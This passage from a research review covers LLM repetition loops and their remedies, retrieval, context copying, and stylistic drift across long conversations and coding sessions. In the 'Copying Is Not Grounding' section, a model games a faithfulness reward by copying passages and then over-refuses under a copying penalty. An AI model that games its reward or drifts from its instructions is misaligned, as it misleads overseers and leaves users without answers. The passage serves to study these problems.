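Retrieval has to be compared with methods that target loops directly before it can count as a remedy for them. The simplest is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. A common version divides positive scores by a number such as 1.15 and multiplies negative scores by it. A presence penalty instead subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token that has already appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts more each time the token appears.

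These penalties can't distinguish a loop from necessary repetition. Code, for example, has to reuse the same commands. In the Gemma study, one model was asked for a Rust program with the penalty set to 1.30. In 22 of 30 attempts, the syntax broke down and the output ran to the length limit. After using the command "writeln!" several times, the model produced the nonexistent command "writable!". It also changed the standard refusal "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". A penalty of 1.15 didn't visibly harm the code, and a larger model handled 1.30, so the safe setting depends on the model and the task.

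DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises a token only if it would continue a run of tokens that has already occurred. Suppose a model has written "the cat sat on the mat the cat sat on the" and gives "mat" a probability of 0.9. DRY then works as follows:

1. The software compares the end of the text with everything before it. The last five tokens, "the cat sat on the", also occur at the start.
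2. It looks up the token that came next at the earlier place, which is "mat". Writing "mat" again would extend a match of length n = 5.
3. If n is at least L, the length of the shortest match that DRY penalises, it subtracts λβ^(n − L) from the score of "mat".
4. The model samples from the adjusted scores as usual.

By default, λ is 0.8, β is 1.75 and L is 2, so a match of a single token carries no penalty. The penalty on "mat" is 0.8 × 1.75³, or about 4.3, which cuts its probability from 0.9 to about 0.11. If the model wrote "mat" anyway and began a third copy, the match would be 11 tokens long and the penalty about 123, which practically rules the token out. Matching stops at newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, and DRY never penalises these "sequence breakers", so lists and speakers' names can recur.

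*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) tested DRY on three models with up to 7 billion parameters, measuring how often a new token extended a repeat of at least four tokens. This happened at 12.4% of steps with no remedy, 8.3% with a repetition penalty and 6.5% with DRY. A placebo that adjusted scores equally often, but without looking for matches, left the rate at 12.1%. Forbidding repeated n-grams lowered the rate to 4.3%, but on a larger model it also lowered accuracy on tests of knowledge and mathematics by more than ten points. When human judges compared outputs for avoiding loops, they preferred DRY's in 48% of pairs and the unadjusted output in 7%.

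Chen and Wang tested DRY independently of Weidmann, its inventor, and got less favourable results. DRY's penalty grows with the length of the repeated match, but a match can't extend past a breaker token. If a loop has six tokens between breakers, as a short line in a data file might, the penalty never exceeds 4.3 however often the line recurs, and self-reinforcement can outgrow it. Across 1,780 outputs, DRY reduced the number of loops from 233 to 109, and all the remaining loops had at most seven tokens between breakers.

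The two studies also differ on side effects. Weidmann and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on Llama 3 70B, while Chen and Wang found losses of 2.5 to 14.2 points on mathematics problems, where a solution has to reuse the same expressions. The studies used different models, which may explain the difference. DRY also interferes with copying that the user wants. On a strict copying test with 160 attempts per model, two models succeeded 126 and 120 times with default settings but only 29 and 17 times with DRY. That would be a serious drawback for a system that has to quote its sources.

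Chen and Wang propose counting how often a continuation has occurred and raising its penalty each time it recurs, regardless of sequence breakers. Adding this to DRY reduced the loops in 1,800 structured outputs from 167 to 34, none of which reached the length limit. Using the count in place of DRY's match length left 92 loops, one of which reached the limit, but restored accuracy on mathematics.

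### Changing the attention memory or single neurons

Other remedies act inside the model. As a model writes, it stores what it has computed for earlier tokens in a memory called the KV cache. To save space, some systems keep only the tokens that have received the most attention. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LoopGuard* that this can make a loop worse, because some attention heads attend almost entirely to the repeated text and the system then discards everything else.

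Xu and colleagues' method, LoopGuard, checks the last 256 tokens for low variety, high compressibility and a long run of near-certain predictions. If at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated stretch from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, which hold the start of the instructions, along with some recent text and a sparse selection of older text. On prompts designed to cause loops, two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters looped at least 93% of the time with greedy decoding. LoopGuard cut this to between 1.3% and 2.7%. However, the test counted an output as a loop only if it had low variety, compressed well and ran almost to the length limit, which are largely the signs LoopGuard checks for. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that LoopGuard may miss repetition that is worded differently each time.

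The Gemma researchers edited the network's weights instead. They compared the model's internal activity before and during a loop, ranked neurons by how much they raised the probability of the repeated token, and tried switching off, reversing or amplifying the top-ranked ones. In the smallest model, reversing a single neuron removed all 13 loops in the 128 outputs used to choose the edit. On new prompts and random seeds, it only reduced loops from 6 to 4 in 96 outputs. An edit to two neurons reduced them to 1, but the model then left out more of the items it should have listed.

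Across four Gemma models, the chosen edits reduced loops on new tests from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs. For the two models that improved most, these edits also worked better than random edits of the same size in at least some settings, but for another model random edits worked about as well. Training Qwen3.5-4B to avoid loops eliminated them in all 181 outputs that had looped before, but 113 of those outputs still ran to the length limit instead of ending on their own.

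With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two larger Gemma models often stopped repeating the same words after the edits but fell into doom loops instead. One generated thousands of tokens expressing doubt about the title of a television episode. The researchers suspect that the model had not learned the title, and editing a few neurons could not supply it, though a retrieved episode guide might.

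## What retrieval does to repetition

The Gemma researchers did not test whether an episode guide would have ended the doom loop about the television title. Other researchers have compared repetition with and without retrieval, mostly in older models writing ordinary prose. In those models, retrieval reduced repetition slightly at best. In very short replies, retrieval almost ended repetition in one newer model but tended to increase it slightly in two others. Adding text to the prompt can also cause a different kind of repetition, in which the model copies the prompt.

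### RETRO and an ordinary model compared

The strongest evidence for retrieval is Wang and colleagues' comparison of RETRO, which attends to retrieved text inside the network, with GPT models they trained on the same 330 billion tokens. The retrieval database held that same training text, so RETRO had no extra information. Both models continued Holtzman and colleagues' 5,000 prompts for up to 200 tokens, using nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. An output counted as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times.

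| Parameters (GPT / RETRO) | Repetitive outputs, GPT | Repetitive outputs, RETRO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million / 148 million | 2.86% | 2.26% | 21% |
| 357 million / 410 million | 1.70% | 1.50% | 12% |
| 1.3 billion / 1.5 billion | 1.44% | 0.96% | 33% |
| 8.3 billion / 9.5 billion | 1.40% | 1.12% | 20% |

Retrieval reduced repetition by about 21% on average, but repetition was already rare, so this prevented only about four repetitive outputs in every thousand. Across all four model sizes, the percentages amount to 370 repetitive outputs out of 20,000 for GPT and 292 for RETRO. That gap is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, although the gaps in the second and fourth rows could each be due to chance.

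Other changes reduce repetition much more. Switching GPT-2 from greedy decoding to nucleus sampling removed almost all of its loops. A larger model can also help more than retrieval. The smallest RETRO predicted unseen text about as well as the second-smallest GPT (perplexity 12.99 vs. 13.18) but repeated itself more often (2.26% vs. 1.70%). RETRO's additional parameters probably don't explain its advantage at the larger sizes, because GPT's rate hardly changed between 1.3 and 8.3 billion parameters.

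Self-BLEU, which measures how similar a model's outputs are to each other, was the same for both models or 0.01 higher for RETRO. Human raters judged 200 continuations from each of the largest models. RETRO scored 3.83 out of 5 for fluency and 3.73 for relevance to the prompt, while GPT scored 3.82 and 3.72. These ratings could hardly have shown the reduction in repetition, since a sample of 200 would contain only two or three repetitive texts from either model.

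The comparison also does not show why RETRO repeated itself less. Wang and colleagues suggest that the retrieved human text helped, but testing this would require a version of RETRO that received unrelated human text. If that version repeated itself just as rarely, the relevance of the passages would not matter.

### Repetition and factuality in the same models

Wang and colleagues also tested factuality, using the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT and its RETRO counterpart. One measure was how often a continuation named a person, place or other entity that did not appear in the reference text. With greedy decoding, RETRO had a lower error rate than GPT after both true prompts (37.4% versus 39.9%) and false prompts (42.5% versus 45.0%). With nucleus sampling, the two models' rates were nearly the same after true prompts (52.1% versus 52.4%) and identical after false ones (56.8%).

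Retrieval therefore helped with facts mainly under greedy decoding, while the repetition test used only nucleus sampling. No single setting in these experiments shows a clear gain in both factual accuracy and repetition. Loops are most common under greedy decoding, so it would have been a harder test of whether retrieval reduces repetition.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, RETRO chose the true answer 24.8% of the time and GPT 23.4%. A database helps little with some of these questions, such as "Are all dogs dogs?", because they are about logic. Retrieval made a bigger difference on Natural Questions after further training, where GPT without documents answered 36.1% of questions correctly and RETRO answered 40.9%. A RETRO variant that also placed the best passage directly in the main network's input reached 54.1%.

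Wang and colleagues built retrieval into RETRO from the start of training, which took 12–26% more computing time for the sizes they reported. Most current systems instead put retrieved passages in the prompt of an already trained model. When Wang and colleagues tried this with their plain GPT models, accuracy fell sharply on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a text. The largest model fell from 72.3% to 24.1%, about the level of random guessing among four endings. Current models have learned to use passages in a prompt, so they should not fail this way. But the result shows that the two designs can behave very differently, and they did not measure repetition with passages in the prompt.

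### kNN-LM and its small gain

*kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) examined kNN-LM, which mixes the model's next-token distribution with one built from similar stored contexts. The researchers gave a small GPT-2 model the first 100 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and had it write the next 150, with and without retrieval. They also tested TRIME, a related system that trains the model and the retrieval component together.

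| | seq-rep-1 | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 with kNN-LM retrieval | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| TRIME without its external database | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| TRIME with its external database | 0.39 | 0.08 |

Here seq-rep-1 is the share of tokens that had already occurred in the continuation. It counts every repeat of "the", so a score of 0.57 does not mean more than half the text was looping. A drop of 0.04 means about six more distinct tokens in a continuation of 150. The paper describes the improvement as "marginal (likely insignificant)". Entity F1 measures how well the names in a continuation match those in the real article, and retrieval did not improve it in either system.

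Three English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations. They preferred the one from plain GPT-2 51% of the time and the one from kNN-LM 49% of the time. They found 37% of the choices difficult, and all three agreed on only 17 of the 45 pairs. Both systems made serious mistakes. One kNN-LM continuation repeated the heading "ZAPU retreat", and one GPT-2 continuation had a person born in 1584 still alive in 1742.

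Retrieval did not fix beam search either. The researchers scored outputs with MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing (higher is closer). With nucleus sampling, GPT-2 scored 0.77 without retrieval and 0.79 with it. With beam search, it scored 0.036 without retrieval and 0.034 with it, and the paper attributes these low scores to repetitive text. MAUVE doesn't measure repetition directly, but the score should have risen if retrieval had removed most of it.

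These results can be consistent with kNN-LM's success at predicting text. On Wikipedia, retrieval lowered the model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, but it made only 42% of the correct next tokens more probable and the other 58% less probable. Perplexity depends on the average logarithm of the probabilities, so a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. With λ = 0.25, a correct token that appears in none of the neighbours loses a quarter of its probability, so its log probability falls by ln(1/0.75), or about 0.29. If another correct token rises from 0.01 to 0.25, its log probability increases by ln 25, or about 3.2, which makes up for 11 such losses. When the model generates continuous text, each token becomes part of the context for later ones, so the many slightly worse predictions may undo the benefit of the few better ones.

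### When the model's own output becomes the query

Retrieval in kNN-LM also became less reliable as the text grew longer. At the start of a continuation, the system searches with a vector that represents human writing. As the model adds tokens, the vector increasingly represents the model's own writing, which may differ from anything in the store of human text, so good matches become harder to find. This is an example of exposure bias, a mismatch between the human text a system was built on and the generated text it must later continue.

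The researchers followed the change with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is low when most of the probability belongs to a few tokens and high when it is spread over many. The entropy of the retrieved distribution grew faster than that of the model's own distribution, and their predictions for the next token increasingly differed. λ stayed at 0.25, so retrieval kept the same influence even as its predictions became less certain. The researchers suggest using retrieval only when its predictions are very certain. They attribute the trend to exposure bias but did not test this by changing the query.

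Less certain retrieval could either let a loop end or keep it going. Suppose the model is repeating a sentence and gives the next repeated token a probability of 0.99. Without retrieval, nucleus sampling at p = 0.8 would always select that token. If the neighbours give it no probability, the mixture gives it 0.75 × 0.99 = 0.74, which is below 0.8, so at least one other token becomes available and the loop can end. But if the neighbours give it a probability of at least about 0.23, its probability in the mixture reaches 0.8, so it is again the only option and the loop continues.

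The paper suggests that retrieval may also stop a model from recovering after it writes something poor. A language model can often become fluent again by attending to its recent output and ignoring older mistakes. Retrieval might find text that resembles a mistake, making the mistake more probable again. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect with toxic language. RETRO's outputs were slightly more toxic than GPT's when it searched the training text and slightly less toxic when it searched Wikipedia. They think toxic prompts retrieved toxic passages. Nobody has shown that loops retrieve more loops in the same way. RETRO does also search with its own recent output, but 200 tokens allow only a few such searches.

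Search agents also turn their own output into queries, writing each new query after reading earlier results. *ITER* examined 26,482 agent runs in which each search returned ten documents. The average number of new documents fell from 10.0 in the first search to 7.6 in the second and 6.6 in the third, and was 3.9 from the eighth search onwards. The agents changed their queries, but often not enough to find new material.

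Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, found a related pattern in 14.44 million search requests that AI agents made in the second half of 2025. When agents were looking for facts, near-duplicate queries became more common as the session went on, but when the task required analysis, agents kept exploring more widely. On average, 54% of the new words in a query had already appeared in the retrieved documents, so earlier results may steer later searches. Some of the repeated searches may be sensible attempts to confirm an answer. The logs don't include the agents' reasoning or final answers, so they can't show whether the agents' prose was repetitive too.

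### Newer models with retrieval on and off

The closest recent test is *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (Damo, Cabrio and Villata, 2025). Four models replied to 5,003 hateful social media posts in at most two sentences, with and without documents from the United Nations and the European Union. The study tried three retrievers and measured the share of repeated n-grams in the replies.

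| Repeated n-grams | No retrieval | BM25 | Sentence-BERT | BGE-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.68% | 0.04% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34% | 0.88% | 1.06% | 0.42% |
| Command-R 7B | 0.02% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.02% |

Mistral's repetition almost disappeared, a far larger effect than Wang and colleagues found. But Llama repeated itself more with all three retrievers and Command-R with two, although their rates remained low. These figures don't match the paper's statement that retrieval reduced repetition for every model. In a separate human evaluation with BGE-M3, raters found Llama's replies more factual with retrieval (2.50 out of 3, compared with 2.14 without), so a model can become more factual without becoming less repetitive.

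Retrieval did make the replies to different posts less alike, plausibly because each post brought different documents into the prompt. The share of distinct two-word phrases rose for every model. For Llama, it rose from 12% to between 17% and 20%. However, the experiment doesn't support the idea that human text breaks loops, because the replying model received only a language model's summaries of the retrieved paragraphs.

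A model writing two-sentence replies also has little opportunity to fall into the loops seen in reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues point out that models often backtrack and recheck earlier steps during long chains of reasoning, which gives them many chances to return to an earlier point.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured long repetition loops in current frontier models with and without retrieval, so it is unknown whether the 2023 results apply to them. A retrieved passage might help when a model repeats itself because it can't recall a fact, but is less likely to help when the model can't find the next step of a proof.

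Some evidence also suggests that too much retrieved text causes repetition. *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) tested 20 models with contexts from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most improved as the context grew, then got worse, and they failed in different ways. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that Mixtral was among the models that generated repeated content in related tests by the data company Databricks. These models are old, and the survey gives no rate for the repetition.

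### Copying the prompt

A model that doesn't repeat its own sentences may still repeat its sources. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, measured this context copying in the written reasoning of seven models. Their overlap rate is the share of n-token runs in the output that also occur in the prompt:

overlap = (runs of n tokens found in the prompt) / (all runs of n tokens in the output)

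Suppose the prompt contains "the bridge opened in 1879" and the model writes "so the bridge opened in 1879". If each word is one token, the output has four 3-grams. All except "so the bridge" occur in the prompt, so the overlap is 75%. The output has no repeated 3-gram, so its seq-rep-3 is zero. A model that keeps writing "I should check again" could have a high seq-rep-3 and an overlap of zero.

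The models solved 10- to 20-step arithmetic problems whose relevant numbers were scattered through a long text. With 8,000 tokens of text, the 3-gram overlap between output and prompt ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. The overlap rose for every model as the text grew to 64,000 tokens, from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. Part of the rise could be coincidence, since a longer prompt contains more short phrases for the output to match. Longer matches are better evidence of copying, and at 64,000 tokens, 52.7% of the 10-token runs in Qwen3.5-9B's output also occurred in the prompt.

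Heavy copying was correlated with wrong answers. At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 55–64% of problems when its 10-gram overlap was below 40%, and wrote about 21,000 tokens of reasoning. Above 40%, its accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while its reasoning grew to more than 58,000 tokens. Among problems with ten steps, accuracy was 68.8% at 20–40% overlap but 6.2% at 40–60%, so harder problems don't explain the drop.

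This doesn't prove that copying caused the errors, since a model may start copying because it has lost track of the problem. Some copying may even be useful. At six of the seven difficulty levels, DeepSeek-V3.2 was more accurate with an overlap of 20–40% than with less. Fang and colleagues also found that in correct answers, DeepSeek-V3.2 copied more of the relevant evidence and less of the surrounding text. Five of the other six models showed a similar pattern, and the exception, Claude Opus 4.5, copied little.

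The experiment used long prompts and no retriever. A good retriever would remove much of the irrelevant text before it reached the model, which might reduce copying. But a prompt with twenty passages, only one of which contains the answer, could cause the same copying.

### Rewarding useful copying

Fang and colleagues trained models with a reward called GEAR that favours copying the relevant evidence:

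reward = accuracy + 0.1 × overlap with evidence − 0.3 × overlap with other text

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with 40% overlap with the evidence and 10% with the rest scores 1.01, but the score falls to 0.86 if the overlap with the rest is 60%. The training data must mark which text is relevant. For ordinary documents, Fang and colleagues did this by choosing a few chunks first and having a language model write a question those chunks could answer.

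The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on Ruler, a test of finding information in long texts.

| Training | Score | 3-gram overlap | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 81.4 | 36.9% | 4,290 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 93.1 | 35.7% | 2,808 |
| Accuracy and evidence overlap | 90.7 | 36.6% | 5,727 |
| Full GEAR reward | 96.2 | 27.0% | 2,066 |

Rewarding overlap with the evidence without penalising other copying gave worse results than rewarding accuracy alone, because a model can earn that reward by copying everything. The penalty alone also did worse, averaging 72.0 in tests of a smaller model, compared with 78.5 for the accuracy reward and 81.3 for full GEAR. These experiments are stronger evidence than the earlier correlation that indiscriminate copying is harmful, although GEAR may also improve reasoning in other ways.

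One example shows that a model can stop copying and still loop. The task was to find the three most frequent words in a long list of invented words. The untrained model copied the list until it reached the token limit, with an overlap of 97.6%. After training for accuracy alone, its overlap was 0%, but it repeated the word "hldjac" until it reached the same limit. The GEAR-trained model answered correctly in 2,920 tokens.

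Real retrieved passages also lead to copying. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B five passages per question and found that 38.8% of the words in its answers belonged to verbatim matches of at least five words. They then trained the model with a common faithfulness reward, the share of sentences that the passages support. Copying rose to 72.8%, the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of reference answers the model matched fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

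The reward encouraged this because copied sentences are almost always supported. If s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and original sentences that the passages support, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, then

reward = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

In RAGTruth's hand-marked responses, the sources failed to support 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of original ones. At those rates, a model that went from copying nothing to copying everything could raise its share of supported sentences from 87.8% to 98.1% without getting any better at writing supported sentences of its own.

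A penalty on copying reduced it to 11.8%, but the model then declined 64.5% of the questions. Pham and colleagues instead gave credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that the passages supported, and that added something beyond the question. Across four models and five sets of questions, this cut the error rate of original sentences by 38% at the median and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. The method is compatible with GEAR, which rewards some copying, because they apply to different text. GEAR applies to a model's reasoning, where copying a relevant number can be a useful step, while Pham and colleagues judged the answer that the reader sees.

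A drawback of the method is that the trained models also refused less often when the passages didn't contain the answer, and an automatic judge preferred the original models' refusals. Pham and colleagues note that the ordinary faithfulness reward already produces exact quotations for users who want them.

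## How style shifts over long exchanges and how the shift is measured

Software can measure repetition by counting matching strings, but a change of style may not produce any. When the museum's guide became chatty, the topic also changed from the bridge's age to the view. Researchers measuring stylistic drift therefore have to rule out both a change of topic and a request for a different style as the cause.

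### Separating style from topic

A tone classifier gives a text a score or a label such as "formal" or "casual". It may be a small network trained for the task or a general language model given written scoring instructions. The topic can affect the result of either, since texts about tax law tend to be formal whoever writes them.

Comparing texts with the same content avoids this. Each conversation in *ConvoDrift* consists of a request for a short text, such as an email or a tweet, followed by five requests to revise it. The revisions change the wording but mostly keep the message. In a sample, the first and last versions averaged 0.85 for similarity in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

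The dataset's labels also separate requested changes from unrequested ones. One label records whether the user asked for a new tone, and another records whether the response became more formal, more casual or neither. In one conversation, the model rewrote a tweet in formal language. The user then asked only for something "shorter and more direct for a busy feed", and the model brought back contractions and hashtags. This looks like unrequested drift, though the mention of a feed may have prompted it.

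Distances between style embeddings measure style on a finer scale than labels do. Ordinary embeddings don't help here because they group texts by subject. Researchers often create style embeddings by training a network to tell whether two texts have the same author. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, point out that a network can do this partly by recognising an author's favourite topics. They controlled for content by using texts from the same conversation, which are probably about the same thing, and the resulting embeddings captured style more independently of content. *StyleDistance* (2024) instead uses near-exact paraphrases, written by a language model, that vary across 40 features of style.

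If E is the embedding, a₀ an early text and aₜ a later one, drift is

drift = 1 − cos(E(a₀), E(aₜ))

This is zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The formula works with an ordinary embedding too, but then it also measures changes in content.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, used ordinary embeddings and subtracted the average embedding of all responses on the same topic. This removes what all responses about free college, for example, have in common, but not the differences between their arguments, so the result still mixes style and content.

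Word-frequency profiles rely on words and phrases that have little to do with the subject. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted hedges such as "as an AI", expressive phrases such as "my favorite", dashes and paragraph breaks, and also measured length. Ko and Geiping computed the entropy of each response's word frequencies, which falls when a model uses fewer different words or uses a few of them more often. Entropy also tends to be lower in shorter texts, so a fall doesn't always mean a change of style.

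Another method keeps the topic fixed by asking the same question repeatedly. Each time, software copies the conversation so far, adds the probe question to the copy, records the answer and deletes the copy, so the probe can't influence the real conversation. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) compares each answer with one the model gave before the conversation began, using the distance formula above and an ordinary embedding. A probe shows how the model would answer that question at that moment, but it may miss a change in the text the user is reading.

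These measures alone don't show whether a user requested the change. Researchers have to label the requests, as in ConvoDrift, or hold the user's words constant, as Reani and colleagues did by replaying the same lines under different style instructions. Ding and colleagues compared results from the same probe after a real session and after meaningless text.

### Fading attention to the opening instruction

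In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) offered an early explanation of drift. They had Llama 2 70B converse with a copy of itself, and it drifted significantly within eight rounds. They linked the drift to attention decay, in which the model's attention to the system prompt falls as the conversation grows.

Attention weights add up to 1, so the opening instruction shares a fixed total with every new turn. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 200-token instruction would get 10% of it in a conversation of 2,000 tokens and 1% in one of 20,000. Real attention is very uneven, but the total is still shared among more tokens as the conversation grows.

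Li and colleagues' remedy, split-softmax, gives some of that attention back to the system prompt without retraining the model. If the system prompt receives a share π of the attention, split-softmax multiplies the attention weights of the prompt's tokens by πᵏ/π and all other weights by (1 − πᵏ)/(1 − π), where k is between 0 and 1. The prompt's share becomes πᵏ, and the weights still add up to 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Lower values of k strengthen the effect, and k = 1 changes nothing.

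If fading attention causes drift, increasing attention to the instruction should reduce it. But extra attention might help whatever the cause, so success would only modestly support this explanation. The explanation also applies only to instructions in the prompt, because a model's default style comes from training and not from earlier tokens that it could stop attending to.

### Drift that settles at a stable level

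*Drift No More?* describes drift as a process that fluctuates around a stable level, whereas attention decay suggests that drift should get worse as a conversation grows. In the paper's rewriting task, the user asks for less and less formality, while the model must keep to exactly three bullet points and a word limit. The researchers ran the task for eight turns with two Llama 3.1 models and Qwen2 7B.

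They did not measure tone directly. They gave GPT-4.1 the same conversation and compared its next-token probabilities, p, with the tested model's, q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

The sum runs over possible next tokens y, and D is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Divergence went up and down but did not keep growing. To estimate its stable level, the researchers fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

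Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise

If b is negative, D tends to fall after high values, and its average change is zero at D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the average change is zero at about D = 20.4.

The researchers interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force, but random noise around a fixed average would also produce them. After an unusually high value, the next one is probably lower, and with purely random fluctuations b would be −1. The slopes for the 70B model were close to that, at −1.05 and −1.01. With reminders, the slope for the 8B model was −2.44. Taken literally, this means that each deviation from the stable level leads to an opposite one 1.44 times as large, so the deviations would grow rather than settle. The data therefore support the claim that divergence did not grow over eight turns, but they don't show that a restoring force limited it.

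The researchers also restated the original instructions at turns 3 and 6. The estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model, although the paper describes a consistent fall. Reminders worked more reliably in a second test, where the models played shop and airline customers. Restating the customer's goal lowered average divergence by 6–12% and raised a judge's scores for keeping to the goal from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

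The rewriting task is weak evidence about unrequested drift because the user asks for the informality. Divergence also covers much more than style. In the paper's example, Llama 3.1 8B keeps a fairly academic tone but exceeds the 130-word limit by writing 170 words, then returns to 125 after a reminder.

### ContextEcho and real coding sessions

Ding and colleagues studied much longer exchanges with no planned change of tone. They collected 57 sessions from 29 people who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, mostly for software and sometimes for writing. They used one session, with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 messages in all, to compare 23 models from 10 organisations.

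At 12 points in this session, they copied the context, told the model to set the coding task aside, and asked it 25 questions. They asked the same questions after filler, which was meaningless text with the same length and turn structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every answer from 0 to 3 without being told which context came before it. The top score was for the cautious manner of a standard assistant, such as "I don't have personal preferences". An answer that simply named Python as the model's favourite language scored 0. The drift gap is

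gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

A positive gap means the real session made the answers less like a standard assistant's. Any requests donors made for a more personal tone are unlikely to explain the gap, because text from unrelated sessions had about the same effect.

The main comparison used five questions about coding, including "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. A selection shows the range:

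| Model | After filler | After the real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | +0.65 |
| Mistral Large | 2.20 | 1.70 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

The gap could not be predicted from a model's developer or from whether it was a reasoning model. Models can also have a gap near zero for different reasons. Llama 3.3 70B answered cautiously in both conditions, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave personal answers even after filler, so it had little room to drift further.

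The change mostly affected how the models presented themselves. Among six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user, such as "Are we friends?", and 0.61 for those about coding, but only 0.09 for questions such as "What is your name?" On simple factual questions, 21 of the 22 models tested had no gap.

Some models also became worse at following format instructions. When Ding and colleagues asked for one command with no introduction or formatting, the four Anthropic models complied less often after real sessions than after filler, by 18 to 53 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1's responses were typically more than seven times as long after real sessions as after filler, although its drift gap was about zero. A probe about preferences can therefore miss a large change in another part of style. Compliance with requests for an exact output,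 such as a single word, did not change.

The size of the gap depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, tested on all 57 sessions, the main judge gave an average gap of 0.17, but averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. Large gaps are more reliable. When Ding and colleagues rechecked Claude Haiku 4.5 with more samples, the gap was 0.90 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and 0.82 with GPT-5. Among models tested in September 2026, the main judge gave gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra.

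### Why compaction did not reset the drift

When a session outgrows the context window, a coding agent compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of only −0.03 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.02), even though compaction removes most of the text that might have caused the drift. The tested model, Claude Sonnet 5, had a small gap to begin with. The interval rules out a full reset to the original style, which would have lowered the gap by about 0.17, but not a partial reset of up to 0.07.

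The experiment does not isolate the reason, but it may be that a summary and the messages that follow it are still the same general kind of text as the original session. In other results, shuffled text from the same session shifted the answers about as much as the text in its original order, so the kind of text seems to matter more than its exact sequence.

Drift can also return quickly. In the main session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single message, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 after five messages to 0.68 after 25. Ding and colleagues measured that session 100 messages after each compaction, by which time any drift the compaction had removed could have come back.

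### What the anchor did

Ding and colleagues also tested an anchor, a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens inserted once before the probe. It reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user. It then demonstrates a bare answer to a request for a command. They compared it with other insertions on ten sessions, using Claude Sonnet 5:

| Inserted text | Average score (0–3) |
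|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo about note headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions given twice, without the demonstration | 2.99 |

The placebos have the same four-message structure as the anchor, so any short, orderly exchange produces some of the improvement. The anchor's wording adds about 0.9 points over the unit-conversion placebo. Simply repeating the anchor's instructions, once before the session and once just before the probe, worked slightly better. The anchor's effect lasted for at least 100 more messages, while the effect of a reminder of the session's original goal faded.

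However, the anchor partly supplies the answers to the test. One of the five questions asks what kind of code the model finds most beautiful, and the model has just read in the anchor that it has no aesthetic preferences. Claude Opus 4.1 also scored 2.77 after the anchor, compared with 0.88 after filler, so it adopted a new style rather than returning to an earlier one. For strict formats that the anchor did not demonstrate, such as a table of comma-separated values, the anchor raised the success rate from 82.1% to 90.2%, but the unit-conversion placebo raised it to 89.4%.

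The anchor's position also mattered. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the anchor scored 3.00 as a recent user message, while the same identity reminder scored 2.57 in the system prompt. This fits the idea that recent text has more influence than the opening instruction, although Ding and colleagues did not measure attention.

### Style passing between models

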